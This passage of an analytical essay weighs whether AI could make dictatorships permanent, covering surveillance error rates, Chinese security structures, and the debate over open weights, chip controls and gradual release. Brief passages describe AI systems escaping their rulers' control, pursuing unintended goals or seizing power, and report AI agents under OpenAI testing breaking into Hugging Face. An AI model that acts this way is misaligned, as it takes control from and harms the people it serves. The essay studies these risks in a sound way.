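In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian use the same two rates to argue that prediction on this scale cannot work. They describe a "calibration dilemma" in which the police can make the software flag fewer people, but it will then miss more real opponents. If a stricter setting reduced the false alarms to 1.4 million but found only 80% of the organisers, for example, it would miss 28,000 of them. If human analysts check every alert, the police lose much of the speed that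 made the software attractive.

This result depends on the false-alarm rate, which better software or repeated screening could lower, so the two authors go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic. If the police ran a second, equally accurate test on everyone the first one flagged, and the two tests' errors were unrelated, about 277,000 people would remain, half of them organisers. A third such test would leave about 137,000, 99% of them organisers.

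In practice, the tests would wrongly flag some of the same people. A priest or a union official meets many people and keeps their secrets, so he might look like an organiser in his messages, his phone's location data and his bank records. If one in ten of the people wrongly flagged looked like organisers on every test, 1.4 million of them would remain however often the police repeated the screening, and only about 9% of the final list would be organisers. The software also can't identify people who will lead the next protest but haven't thought of it yet.

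A regime may not mind false alarms. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials' incentives lead them to accept many of them, and even mass internment, to avoid missing a real threat. Instead of arresting a person who is flagged, the police might just visit him or stop him from travelling to the capital. The political scientist Minxin Pei estimates that China's two main watch lists already contain between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, so a list of 14 million would not be far outside what the state already handles.

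False alarms can cause a backlash if they affect enough people. During the pandemic, China gave people green, yellow or red health codes. Those with a red code could be confined to their homes, and some were never told why they had one. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned people's codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about their frozen bank deposits. Nationwide protests against the lockdowns followed that November, and on 7 December the government announced that it would broadly relax the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a failure of automated control, though the regime survived the policy retreat and the police later detained some of the protesters.

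Pan thinks this backlash came from the lockdowns disrupting so many people's daily lives. If most people notice only that there is less street crime, they may support the cameras. Small mistakes can even seem funny. Pan once asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting part of the Great Wall, and it deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket prices, when Mao Zedong came up. In *Normalization of Censorship*, Tony Zirui Yang (2025) finds that censoring everyday material as well as politics can make censorship seem normal and reduce resistance to it. So a regime might provoke less anger with minor intrusions into everyone's life than with severe intrusions into many people's lives.

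### Who does the watching

Minxin Pei's book *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that Chinese surveillance depends more on people and party organisation than on devices. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates from local yearbooks that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people are general informants, most of them unpaid. Universities, state firms and neighbourhood committees carry out much of the surveillance, so the secret police can be fairly small. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) puts the main domestic security agency at about 100,000 agents.

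Special party committees coordinate all this. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target and check where he is and whom he meets. Electronic surveillance can't always do that, because he can put on a mask or leave his phone at home. Pei says other governments can buy the cameras but can't import a party with members in every workplace.

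Pei's evidence mostly predates AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents could take over much of the office work he describes, such as reading informants' reports, comparing them with phone records and scheduling the watchers. Xiao Qiang, a researcher at Berkeley, told TechCrunch that language models would make censorship significantly more efficient than keyword filters and manual review. Roberts says in Truex's interview that a government using machines would need to rely less on people whose interests differ from its own.

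Law reports that, as of March 2026, software does the first screening in Chinese censorship, but people still decide the ambiguous cases. He also thinks it is unclear whether AI has made domestic security much cheaper. Replacing unpaid informants would not save much money, and informants hear things that microphones miss, such as what a neighbour says on the stairs. AI could replace many of the clerks in the system Pei describes well before it replaced the people who follow, question and arrest suspects, and a regime can fall if those people refuse to do their jobs.

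### Rivals, heirs and machines

Pei thinks only insiders pose a plausible threat to China's leader, Xi Jinping, today. Better surveillance could help him watch them, but it would also give more power to whoever runs it. In South Korea in 1979, the head of the intelligence service shot and killed the dictator Park Chung-hee at dinner. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who headed military security, led the investigation and used his position to take power himself.

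A ruler with AI could try to do without a security chief by controlling the system directly. That makes succession harder. If only he can give the system orders, nobody can legitimately command it when he dies or has a stroke. If he gives his heir access in advance, the heir can use it against him. He could require several people to approve the transfer, but they could agree to carry it out early. Leaving the AI in charge would avoid this problem, provided it still did what he had intended decades later.

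Economic decline would also strain the regime's security system. Pei says Chinese surveillance works fairly well while it has few targets, but could be overwhelmed if a slump drove another 1% of the population into protest or other antisocial activity. Local governments pay about 85% of domestic security costs, and many are short of money. The cameras also need regular cleaning for face recognition to work. Law cites an estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion.

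Poverty alone does not guarantee collapse, though. North Korea's regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. AI might also weaken the link between prosperity and political freedom. Dictators have usually needed educated workers to keep up with foreign rivals, and those workers can strike, emigrate or demand a say in government. If machines produced most of the wealth, the ruler could do without the workers' cooperation. Foreign competition would still threaten him unless his regime ruled the whole world.

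The ruler might also lose control of the machines. A disloyal general usually commands only part of the army, but a flaw in software shared by every drone could disable the whole force or turn it against the ruler. Engineers could plant such a flaw, or foreign hackers could find one. The AI might also pursue goals that nobody intended. The ruler could run several independent systems to check one another, much as dictators maintain rival armed forces, but he would need people or more machines to resolve conflicts between them. If an AI system seized power, the dictatorship would end, but the population might be no freer.

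### How fast a regime could adopt AI

Many scenarios of lasting dictatorship assume that AI will replace officials and soldiers quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt those products. Even if invention is fast, adoption can take decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity at first, when owners just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and production lines so that each machine could have its own motor.

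A security ministry would face similar delays. It would have to connect incompatible databases, retrain its staff and discover which of the software's mistakes were dangerous. Meanwhile its opponents could learn to evade the new system, and foreign governments could respond to it.

However, some of the barriers Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weaker in a dictatorship. They expect safety rules and fear of costly errors to slow the use of AI where mistakes do serious harm, but a secret police force that wrongly detains someone has no reason to fear a lawsuit. Truex says China already has about 400 million surveillance cameras. Slow adoption also only postpones the problem, so it is a weak objection to a forecast about the next few centuries. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves include mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule among the risks of AI as a normal technology.

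### Danger without permanence

A dictatorship can do enormous harm without lasting forever. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years and caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million people, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the population. In Iran, street cameras did not prevent huge protests in January 2026. The regime put them down with live ammunition and foreign militias, and Anastasopoulos and Lian, who use Iran as an example, say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

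People who expect such a regime to fail still accept that AI is good at finding people whom the police already suspect, which is enough to put a known dissident in prison. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) argues that face recognition, automated censorship and predictive policing already strengthen authoritarian governments. These systems are unreliable, but their errors also do harm, because the police may question or detain people who are wrongly flagged.

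AI could make a large difference to the people living under a regime even if it didn't remove every threat to that regime. If it halved the typical yearly failure rate, the median regime would last about 28 years instead of 14. Someone who was 20 when the regime took power would then have an even chance of still living under it at 48.

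## The case for open development and step-by-step adjustment

No single text sets out the case for openness as a defence against permanent dictatorship. A science-fiction writer worked out part of it in the 1990s, a machine-learning teacher and a cryptocurrency founder added to it in 2023, and technology companies took up some of it in 2026, mostly for other reasons. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

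1. A dictatorship can become permanent only if its rulers gain a decisive lead over everyone who might remove them.
2. Releasing technology widely keeps such leads small.
3. Citizens and rival states can use the same tools to defend themselves.
4. If the technology arrives in small steps, people have time to adapt to each one.
5. Keeping AI under central control would mean building the very apparatus of surveillance and enforcement that people fear.

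Developers should therefore publish what they build and release it gradually. Few supporters accept all five claims, and several attach conditions. The claim about central control also doesn't show that open development is safe, because both could be dangerous.

### Watching the watchers

Bentham knew that his prison inspector might abuse his position, so he planned to let the public visit the inspection house and see what the inspector was doing. David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, applied a similar idea to a whole society in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He asked readers to imagine two cities with cameras on every lamppost. In one, the pictures go only to police headquarters. In the other, anyone can look through any camera, including the ones inside police headquarters.

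Street crime might be equally rare in both cities, but only residents of the second could check how the police treat a prisoner. Brin expected cameras to spread regardless of the law, so he cared more about who could see the pictures than about stopping the cameras. He had little faith in privacy laws because he thought they would restrict ordinary people more than officials who can watch in secret.

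The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected in Wired in 2008 that equal information does not bring equal power. If a police officer asks for your identity card, you can ask for his, but he can still arrest you. Brin thought this was a reason to watch the police more closely, since ordinary people have rarely managed to hide from the powerful.

His remedy works best where someone can punish the abuses that cameras record. In 2020 a teenager in Minneapolis filmed a police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck, and her video helped convict the officer of murder. It would have been much less useful in a country where the government tells judges how to rule. Mutual surveillance is therefore more promising for keeping a democracy from becoming a dictatorship than for ending an existing dictatorship.

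### Who holds the full model

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, extended the argument from cameras to AI models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its users will never do harm with it. A regulator who insists on that guarantee has to deny the public the model itself and allow them only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. But people inside the company still have the full model, and they can retrain it for any purpose and use it to build a better one. If AI becomes extremely powerful, anyone who wants power will try to join these people, bribe them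 or steal from them. A model is a file of numbers, so a thief can copy it easily. Howard concludes that the rules would mainly restrict the people who obey them.

He also thinks governments could not enforce such rules without mass surveillance. AI developers train models on the same kind of chips used for computer games, and thousands of gamers could connect their machines to train a model together. Howard cites the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit, who studied how to build monitoring into chips. Shavit warned that complete enforcement would mean policing people's personal computers, which he considered unacceptable. Howard would rather make people liable for harmful uses of AI, require them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and improve security at places like chemical laboratories.

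The venture capitalist Albert Wenger makes a similar point in *AI Safety Between Scylla and Charybdis and an Unpopular Way Forward*. If a government lets only regulated companies build advanced AI, it also has to stop everyone else from publishing it. As technology improves, the government has to decide who can buy faster chips and who can see new algorithms.

The controls would have to grow as training became cheaper. Howard puts the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million. If, for example, better chips and methods cut the cost of matching it by two-thirds every year, that cost would fall to about $1.2 million after four years and less than $140,000 after six. A government that wanted to keep that level of ability out of private hands could begin by watching a few large companies but would end up watching universities, small firms and perhaps hobbyists.

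Only a few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models at any given time. Wenger relies on this himself when he proposes a temporary, voluntary moratorium on much larger open models. Gamers pooling their computers would find it hard to compete, since home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links between chips in a data centre. A government could therefore license the largest training runs by inspecting a limited number of buildings, but getting rid of a model that millions of people had already downloaded would require searching their computers. Howard and Wenger's warning about state power is much more convincing as an objection to banning downloaded models than to licensing training runs.

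Wenger does not think openness alone is safe either. He believes the power to destroy always grows faster than the power to rebuild, and that people will have to give up most of their privacy so that others can discover a biological weapon before its maker releases it. He grew up in a small community where neighbours checked on anyone who had not left the house for a day, and he thinks this kind of openness does not need a powerful state. He admits people would need much better protection from the consequences of disclosure, and expects some countries to choose harsh government control instead. In those countries, the secret police could use personal information that was already public instead of having to collect it themselves.

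### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares the fear of lock-in but does not want all technology to move faster. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Despots used to have limited attention and relied on distant officials, which left people some freedom. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees. He worries that similar technology could let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control a country, and that such a regime could stay "locked in" forever.

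Buterin's answer is "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. Developers would concentrate on technology that makes people harder to attack. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he also asks whether a technology spreads power or concentrates it. A medieval castle protects the people inside but leaves them dependent on its lord. He prefers the kind of defence that democratic Switzerland has. His examples of progress include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to misleading posts.

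This gives developers a way to choose what to work on. Face-recognition software for crowds mainly helps whoever owns the cameras, while an encrypted messaging app protects its users from both criminals and the police, though how much encryption has helped people in real autocracies is a separate question. Someone who simply favoured openness would publish both tools, but Buterin would put his effort into the messaging app. Other cases are harder to sort, such as a program that finds security flaws, which helps a computer's owner fix them but also helps a hacker exploit them.

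Buterin also accepts some central control. According to ChainCatcher's summary (2025), he proposed legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, and a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99%. In his design, large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed permission every week. The permission would cover either every chip or none, so nobody could use it to shut down a rival. Control would still be central, but the three bodies would have much less discretion than a licensing board has.

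By the end of 2025 he doubted that technology would spread enough by itself. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, describes his proposals for "forced diffusion". They include common technical standards, an end to contracts that stop employees from joining competitors, and copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified program to share the modified code. He would also encourage companies to build products that work with a dominant platform without its owner's permission. On this view, publishing an idea does little to spread power if one company still controls the system everybody uses.

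Part of Buterin's optimism comes from environmental history. One generation of technology caused smog and damaged the ozone layer, and people used the next to repair much of the harm. He stresses that this took deliberate effort. After lock-in, people may not get a second attempt, because the regime could stop anyone from building the technology that would weaken it. Defences would have to be ready first, which is a reason both to develop them quickly and not to release dangerous tools until those defences exist.

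### The companies' version

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies issued an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's copy has 25 signatories, including Meta and Microsoft, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined even though they mostly offer closed models, but that Anthropic did not. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison sees the letter as an attempt to discourage the American government from banning or limiting open-weight models.

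The signatories mostly write about competition, costs and American leadership, and do not mention dictatorship. Their argument about security is more relevant to lock-in. They say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that if everyone relied on a few closed models, one breach or hidden failure could affect a large part of society. They admit that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

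They gained an example that month, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres* reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, closed tools such as Anthropic's Claude Opus treated the logs as possibly malicious. The company instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. The case shows how a supplier's restrictions can hinder a defender. But the open model only helped investigate the attack after it had happened, so the case is weak evidence that defenders with open models can hold off attackers with better ones. Amodei responded to the open-weight camp by calling for chip controls and for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

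Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, makes a broader argument in *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but that justice would be fairer than it is today if everyone had one. Similarly, he argues that widespread access to superhuman security tools would let people protect every system from hacking. He also warns that a government with too much power could become totalitarian. He therefore argues that individuals should face restrictions on their AI only when truly necessary, and should have a private mode that even Meta cannot read.

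He makes several exceptions. He says AI companies should keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models, and governments should control dangerous physical materials. He wants the American government to get unfinished versions of new models so that it can protect critical systems before the public release. He also wants the United States to keep restricting exports of AI chips to slow foreign developers. Meta promises to release only "some" of its models openly. Axios' report on the essay (2026) says the company was opening the weights of one model, Muse Glimmer, and planned to do the same with a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2.

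Zuckerberg expects the police to stay ahead of criminals partly because they can run the same models with more computing power. A secret police force would have the same advantage over dissidents. Even if both had the same model, the secret police might be able to run a thousand copies for every one a dissident could run. In a democracy, courts and elections can limit how the police use this advantage, but a dictatorship has no such limits. Zuckerberg's balance of power therefore depends on institutions such as courts and elections, which access to AI does not provide.

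Zuckerberg acknowledges that the balance could also fail if an AI system that improves itself got 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. A company with 1% of the world's computing power would then have roughly as much effective power as everyone else combined. His solution is that companies that want to empower the public should build enough computing power and devote most of it to people's own goals. The public would have to trust a few companies to keep that commitment.

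Platformer, a technology newsletter, criticises him for treating safety as a question of who holds power instead of whether people can control AI at all. Rival AI agents protect their owners only if they do what their owners want.

Meta's commercial interests may also affect how long it stays open. Zuckerberg claimed in a manifesto covered by Time that open-source AI would stop power from concentrating in a few companies. At the time, he could say that Meta did not depend on selling access to its models (Fortune, 2025). The Indian Express reports that Meta has since begun selling them. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, asks whether the company will follow its own stated principles.

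### Open research, open weights and gradual release

People use "openness" for several different practices, and each supports a different part of the argument.

| What the developer does | Who benefits most | Contribution to preventing lock-in | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes its methods | States and companies with chips and experts | Helps rivals catch up | No |
| Releases a model's weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Lets people use and alter the model without permission | No |
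| Gradually improves a closed product | Its customers | Gives the public time to learn what AI can do | Yes, by changing or withdrawing the product |

Suppose a group of dissidents want to search thousands of leaked documents for evidence of corruption. They could download an open-weight model and run it on a laptop without an internet connection, though it would probably be weaker than the best closed models because it has to fit on the laptop. If they used a closed service instead, its owner might keep records that the police could demand, and the government could block access to it. A published training method would not help them, because they cannot afford to train a model.

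Releasing weights also doesn't remove the developer's lead. If a company releases each model a year after building it, everyone else stays about a year behind. Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Under his plan, though, most people would use AI that runs on company servers, so the companies could still change it or cut off people's access.

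### How small steps give people time

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it worried that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. In February it released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Because the weights were open, OpenAI could stop after any stage but could not withdraw the versions it had already released.

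OpenAI's later argument for gradual release was about closed products. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published in February 2023, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that society should get increasingly powerful systems one after another, rather than have a single chance to get everything right. This would let people learn about the benefits and dangers while the stakes were still fairly low, and give governments time to write rules. He also said the company had been wrong to think it should release everything.

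Jamie Bernardi and colleagues described adjustment in more detail in their 2024 paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage afterwards. Suppose a new model can identify anonymous authors from their writing style. Parliament could avoid some of the harm by forbidding the police to use it without a warrant. Authors could defend themselves by having another model rewrite their work in a neutral style. A court could award compensation to someone the police had wrongly arrested. The paper describes a repeated cycle of identifying risks, developing responses and putting them into practice.

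Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in 2025 about "adaptation buffers". The first model with a new ability is usually expensive, and only a few organisations can build it. Within a few years, cheaper methods make the same ability available to many more people. Toner thinks governments should use the interval to prepare, because they cannot indefinitely prevent the ability from spreading. For example, if an AI system proves able to help someone design a pathogen, governments have time to improve disease monitoring before cheap models can do the same.

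The benefit of small steps depends on how fast society can respond. For example, if the potential for harm from AI grows by 12 units a year and people can build 1.5 units of defence a month, releasing the whole year's progress at once would put them 12 units behind, and they would need eight months to catch up. If developers instead release one unit a month, people can deal with each in about three weeks and are never more than one unit behind. But if people can build only half a unit of defence a month, they will be six units behind at the end of the year either way, and will fall further behind every year after that. Smaller steps then make little difference unless people also speed up defence, as Buterin suggests, or slow AI down.

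Supporters of openness disagree about slowing down. In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for "pacing" AI development, but Zuckerberg did not join them (Yank-Jacobs, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*). He had written in August that delaying American models by even a month could endanger the country's lead. Wide release and gradual release can therefore conflict, because a country racing its rivals may not wait for people to adapt.

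Adaptation is also harder in autocracies, where it matters most. The police can use the time between steps to learn the new technology, while citizens have no free press or independent courts to help them respond. In a democracy, small steps can hide the growth of government surveillance because each measure looks reasonable on its own. The gradual approach protects a democracy only if somebody tracks their combined effect.

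### Which lead would openness reduce?

In "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separately considered openness about source code, scientific research, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly good in the short term, because more people could use and improve the technology, but he was much less sure about the long term.

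Bostrom's main worry was that openness would reduce the lead that any one developer has in the race to advanced AI. A company that is a year ahead of its rivals can spend six months testing whether its new system is safe and still finish first. If its rivals have read all its research and are only a month behind, it would lose the race by testing for that long. A developer might then skip any precaution that takes time. Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in both the short and the long term, but that openness about source code and science could make this problem worse. He also recognised that openness might make it harder for a small group to monopolise the technology.

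Close competition between AI developers denies a would-be dictator a decisive lead, but it also leaves responsible developers less time to be careful. People who think a seizure of power is the greatest danger will see this competition as a benefit, while those who worry more about losing control of AI may prefer one careful leader, if they trust it. Zuckerberg replies that nobody should trust a single leader with that much power, however good its intentions.

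Openness also reduces a leading country's advantage in knowledge more than its advantage in computing power, factories or soldiers. Two countries may have the same open-weight model, but if one has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many copies.

The claim that permanent dictatorship requires a decisive lead is also open to doubt. A ruler who only wants to stay in power at home needs a lead only over his own citizens, and he already controls the police, the prisons and the telephone network. Open-weight models could help him, because he would not need to develop his own or buy them from a foreign company that might refuse to sell. Whether wide access helps citizens more than governments is an empirical question.

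Supporters of openness can reply that if many countries have advanced AI, a dictatorship cannot conquer them all, and those countries can shelter its exiles and supply its opponents with tools. Caplan, too, thought lock-in was far less likely in a world with many independent countries. This makes openness more promising for preventing a permanent world dictatorship than for saving the people of one country.

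### Can billions of people keep each other in check?

David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, attacks the idea of a balance of power in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* (2026). He compares it to giving everyone on Earth a very big gun and hoping that the good people will outshoot the bad. During the Cold War, strategists spent whole careers trying to keep the balance between two main nuclear powers stable. Wroe sees no reason to assume that 8.3 billion people with superintelligent AI would settle into a stable balance. If only one in a million of them wanted to cause a catastrophe, that would be 8,300 people. Even if a stable balance eventually emerged, a period of destructive cyberattacks might come first.

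One reply is that most of those people would face defenders with more resources. This is fairly persuasive for software, where one engineer can find a flaw and send the repair to millions of computers. It is much less persuasive for biology, because a new virca can spread around the world before anyone has distributed a vaccine. Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, but he still treats biology as a special case. Wroe thinks this shows that Zuckerberg's strategy is unreliable, since it needs an exception for the most dangerous use. The exception does not refute the argument for other technology. But somebody has to decide which models are too dangerous and enforce the decision, so even Zuckerberg's version of openness needs some central authority.

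Wroe also rejects the comparison between regulation and tyranny. He says nobody is proposing unlimited AI for governments and none for the public, and that the real alternative is careful regulation by elected governments. Democracies already license nuclear power stations, airlines and medicines without turning into police states. Howard and Wenger would answer that AI software is much easier to copy than a power station, so enforcement would intrude further into people's lives. An elected government could also leave those powers to a successor that did not intend to hold another fair election.

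Wroe accepts step-by-step adjustment. He thinks that if developers deploy AI cautiously, defenders can keep pace with attackers and safety with capability. But he distrusts open weights, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded and adapt it for malicious purposes.

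## The case for restricting dangerous technology

People who want to restrict dangerous technology worry that an autocrat will gain a lead nobody else can overcome, and that weapons of mass destruction will become so easy to make that a murderous individual will use one. These risks call for different remedies. Denying chips to China addresses the first risk but would not stop a terrorist in the United States. Keeping the public from downloading dangerous models addresses the second, though a government could still train its own.

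### What Amodei fears

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered acting against open models, possibly with sanctions on Chinese labs accused of copying American models. Microsoft and many other companies objected in an open letter on 24 July, which Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July Anthropic published a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining his position.

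Amodei says Anthropic has never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has. It could then use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks it doesn't matter whether such a government publishes its models. The most dangerous model might be one that Chinese engineers train in secret and give only to the army for its drones and to the Ministry of State Security for surveillance. A law that stopped American firms from using Kimi would not affect that model.

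His lesser fear is that powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, or could have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue goals nobody intended. He thinks open weights can be riskier in these cases, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw them after release. But he sees no point in banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because a ban on legitimate businesses is unlikely to stop terrorists.

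He proposes three measures instead. The United States would stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It would also act against companies that copy the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would have to go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The tests are his main answer to misuse, while the other two measures are mainly meant to keep China from taking the lead.

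### Why chips, and why copying

The argument for chip controls depends on scaling laws, the finding that models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing power to train them. Amodei argues that China cannot make enough advanced chips itself, so without American chips it cannot build more powerful models than the United States. Chips are also easier to control than ideas, because only a few companies make the best ones and customs officers can seize shipments.

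Amodei is worried about a kind of copying called distillation, in which a developer might send millions of questions to a leading model and train its own model to give similar answers. This takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so it partly offsets the chip controls. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the Americans, but not level with them.

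American policy in July 2026 was looser than he wanted. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports that approved Chinese buyers could get Nvidia's H200 chips by paying a 25% surcharge, while the newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. Some H200s had already shipped to fill orders from companies including Tencent and ByteDance, though a senior American official called the quantity trivial. The newspaper also cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%.

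With a gap that small, it is hard to argue that the controls have kept Chinese models far behind. Amodei can reply that smuggling and distillation have undermined the controls, which is why he wants to stop both. Even if the models were equally good, the country with more chips could run more automated researchers.

Chip controls are much less promising against repression at home. If one modern chip can run a small model at 20,000 tokens a second, about 8,100 chips could read the 14 trillion tokens that 1.4 billion people might produce each day. xAI's Colossus data centre opened in 2024 with about 100,000 chips. Controls tight enough to keep China from leading the world could still leave its police with enough chips to read everyone's messages. However, Geedge, a Chinese company that sells censorship systems, has reportedly faced a chip shortage.

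### Could the protected leader become the oppressor?

Anthropic sells its models to the American government, including for defence. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a commentary from a London law firm, concludes that Amodei objects to powerful AI only when the wrong state has it. It accepts that he may be right about American policy but says his argument is not about safety. Controls that hold back every foreign rival would also protect whoever later takes over the American government or the country's leading AI company.

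Amodei has warned that democracies could misuse AI too. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he agrees that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. He does not think only one or a few companies will exist as a result, but he doubts that open models would solve the problem, since people still need chips to run them.

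The disagreement is largely about how likely the protected country is to abuse its lead. Suppose that without chip controls China has a 2% chance of gaining a decisive lead and the United States has a 4% chance, and that controls change these chances to 0.5% and 10%. Suppose also that a Chinese lead would certainly end in a world dictatorship, and that an American lead would do so with probability q. The total risk is then 2% + 4%·q without controls and 0.5% + 10%·q with them. Controls reduce the risk only if q is below 25%.

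These numbers are invented, but the trade-off is real. Someone who trusts American courts and elections will think q is far below 25%, but someone who expects a president with obedient machines to ignore the courts may not. Anything that made it harder for American leaders to misuse AI would lower q and so strengthen the case for chip controls.

### Could controls help the rival?

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics also say cutting China off from American chips mainly helps its own chip industry. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from a local supplier, which can spend the money on better factories.

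Amodei would withhold chipmaking machines as well as chips, which should slow Chinese chipmakers down. China was also trying to build its own chip industry well before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022, so some of the industry's growth would have happened anyway. Still, the controls guarantee Chinese chipmakers a large market. If they eventually catch up, the United States will have gained some years but lost its leverage. That could be worthwhile if the next few years decide who leads in AI, as Amodei expects, but it could be a mistake if the contest lasts for decades.

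Something similar has already happened with software. The Next Web reports that the Chinese company Zhipu launched its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, a day after an American ban took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. Zhipu said the ban showed that customers could not rely on American models, and its shares rose 33%.

The chip controls might also make the safety tests harder to arrange. Amodei says the tests would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to them while the controls were holding China back. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because an engineered pandemic would hurt China too. There is some precedent for this, since Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War but still joined it in signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. However, the convention had no inspectors,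 and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. An agreement on AI tests would need a way to find out whether a country was hiding a model.

### Is it a ban under another name?

Mike Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Amodei of opposing a ban while trying to outlaw the conditions that make good open models possible. Masnick objects mainly to the crackdown on distillation, not to every measure. He says chip controls have their own problems but at least are not aimed at a business model.

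Masnick (2026), who edits the technology blog Techdirt, considers distillation learning rather than theft. He thinks Anthropic is badly placed to complain, because it built a library of pirated books to train its own models and later paid authors a large settlement. He argues that if regulators test every capable model, they will catch dangerous abilities wherever those came from, so stopping distillation would remove cheaper competitors without improving safety. He also expects mandatory testing to turn into paperwork that only the largest companies can afford. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who warn of such "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

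Amodei opposes distillation mainly because he wants to slow down a rival state, and Masnick's point about it doesn't address that reason. Safety tests would not cover a model that the Chinese army kept secret. But Amodei also says distillation cannot make Chinese models as good as American ones, so it could contribute to a decisive Chinese lead only indirectly, by narrowing the gap that a later breakthrough by Chinese researchers would have to close.

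It is harder to answer the objection that testing could amount to a ban on the most capable open models. Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. That would spare small developers, but not a company whose open model was good enough to compete with Anthropic's. A company with a closed model could pass the tests by adding safeguards and monitoring its customers. Users of an open model could remove its safeguards, so regulators might reasonably fail it even if the two models had the same abilities.

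Amodei thinks there may be ways around this, and mentions research on modular training by Anthropic and another company, AE Studio. He says testing should settle whether open models are more dangerous. Whether his position amounts to a ban therefore depends on whether developers can make a very capable open model that stays safe after people alter it, which nobody yet knows.

### The urn of inventions

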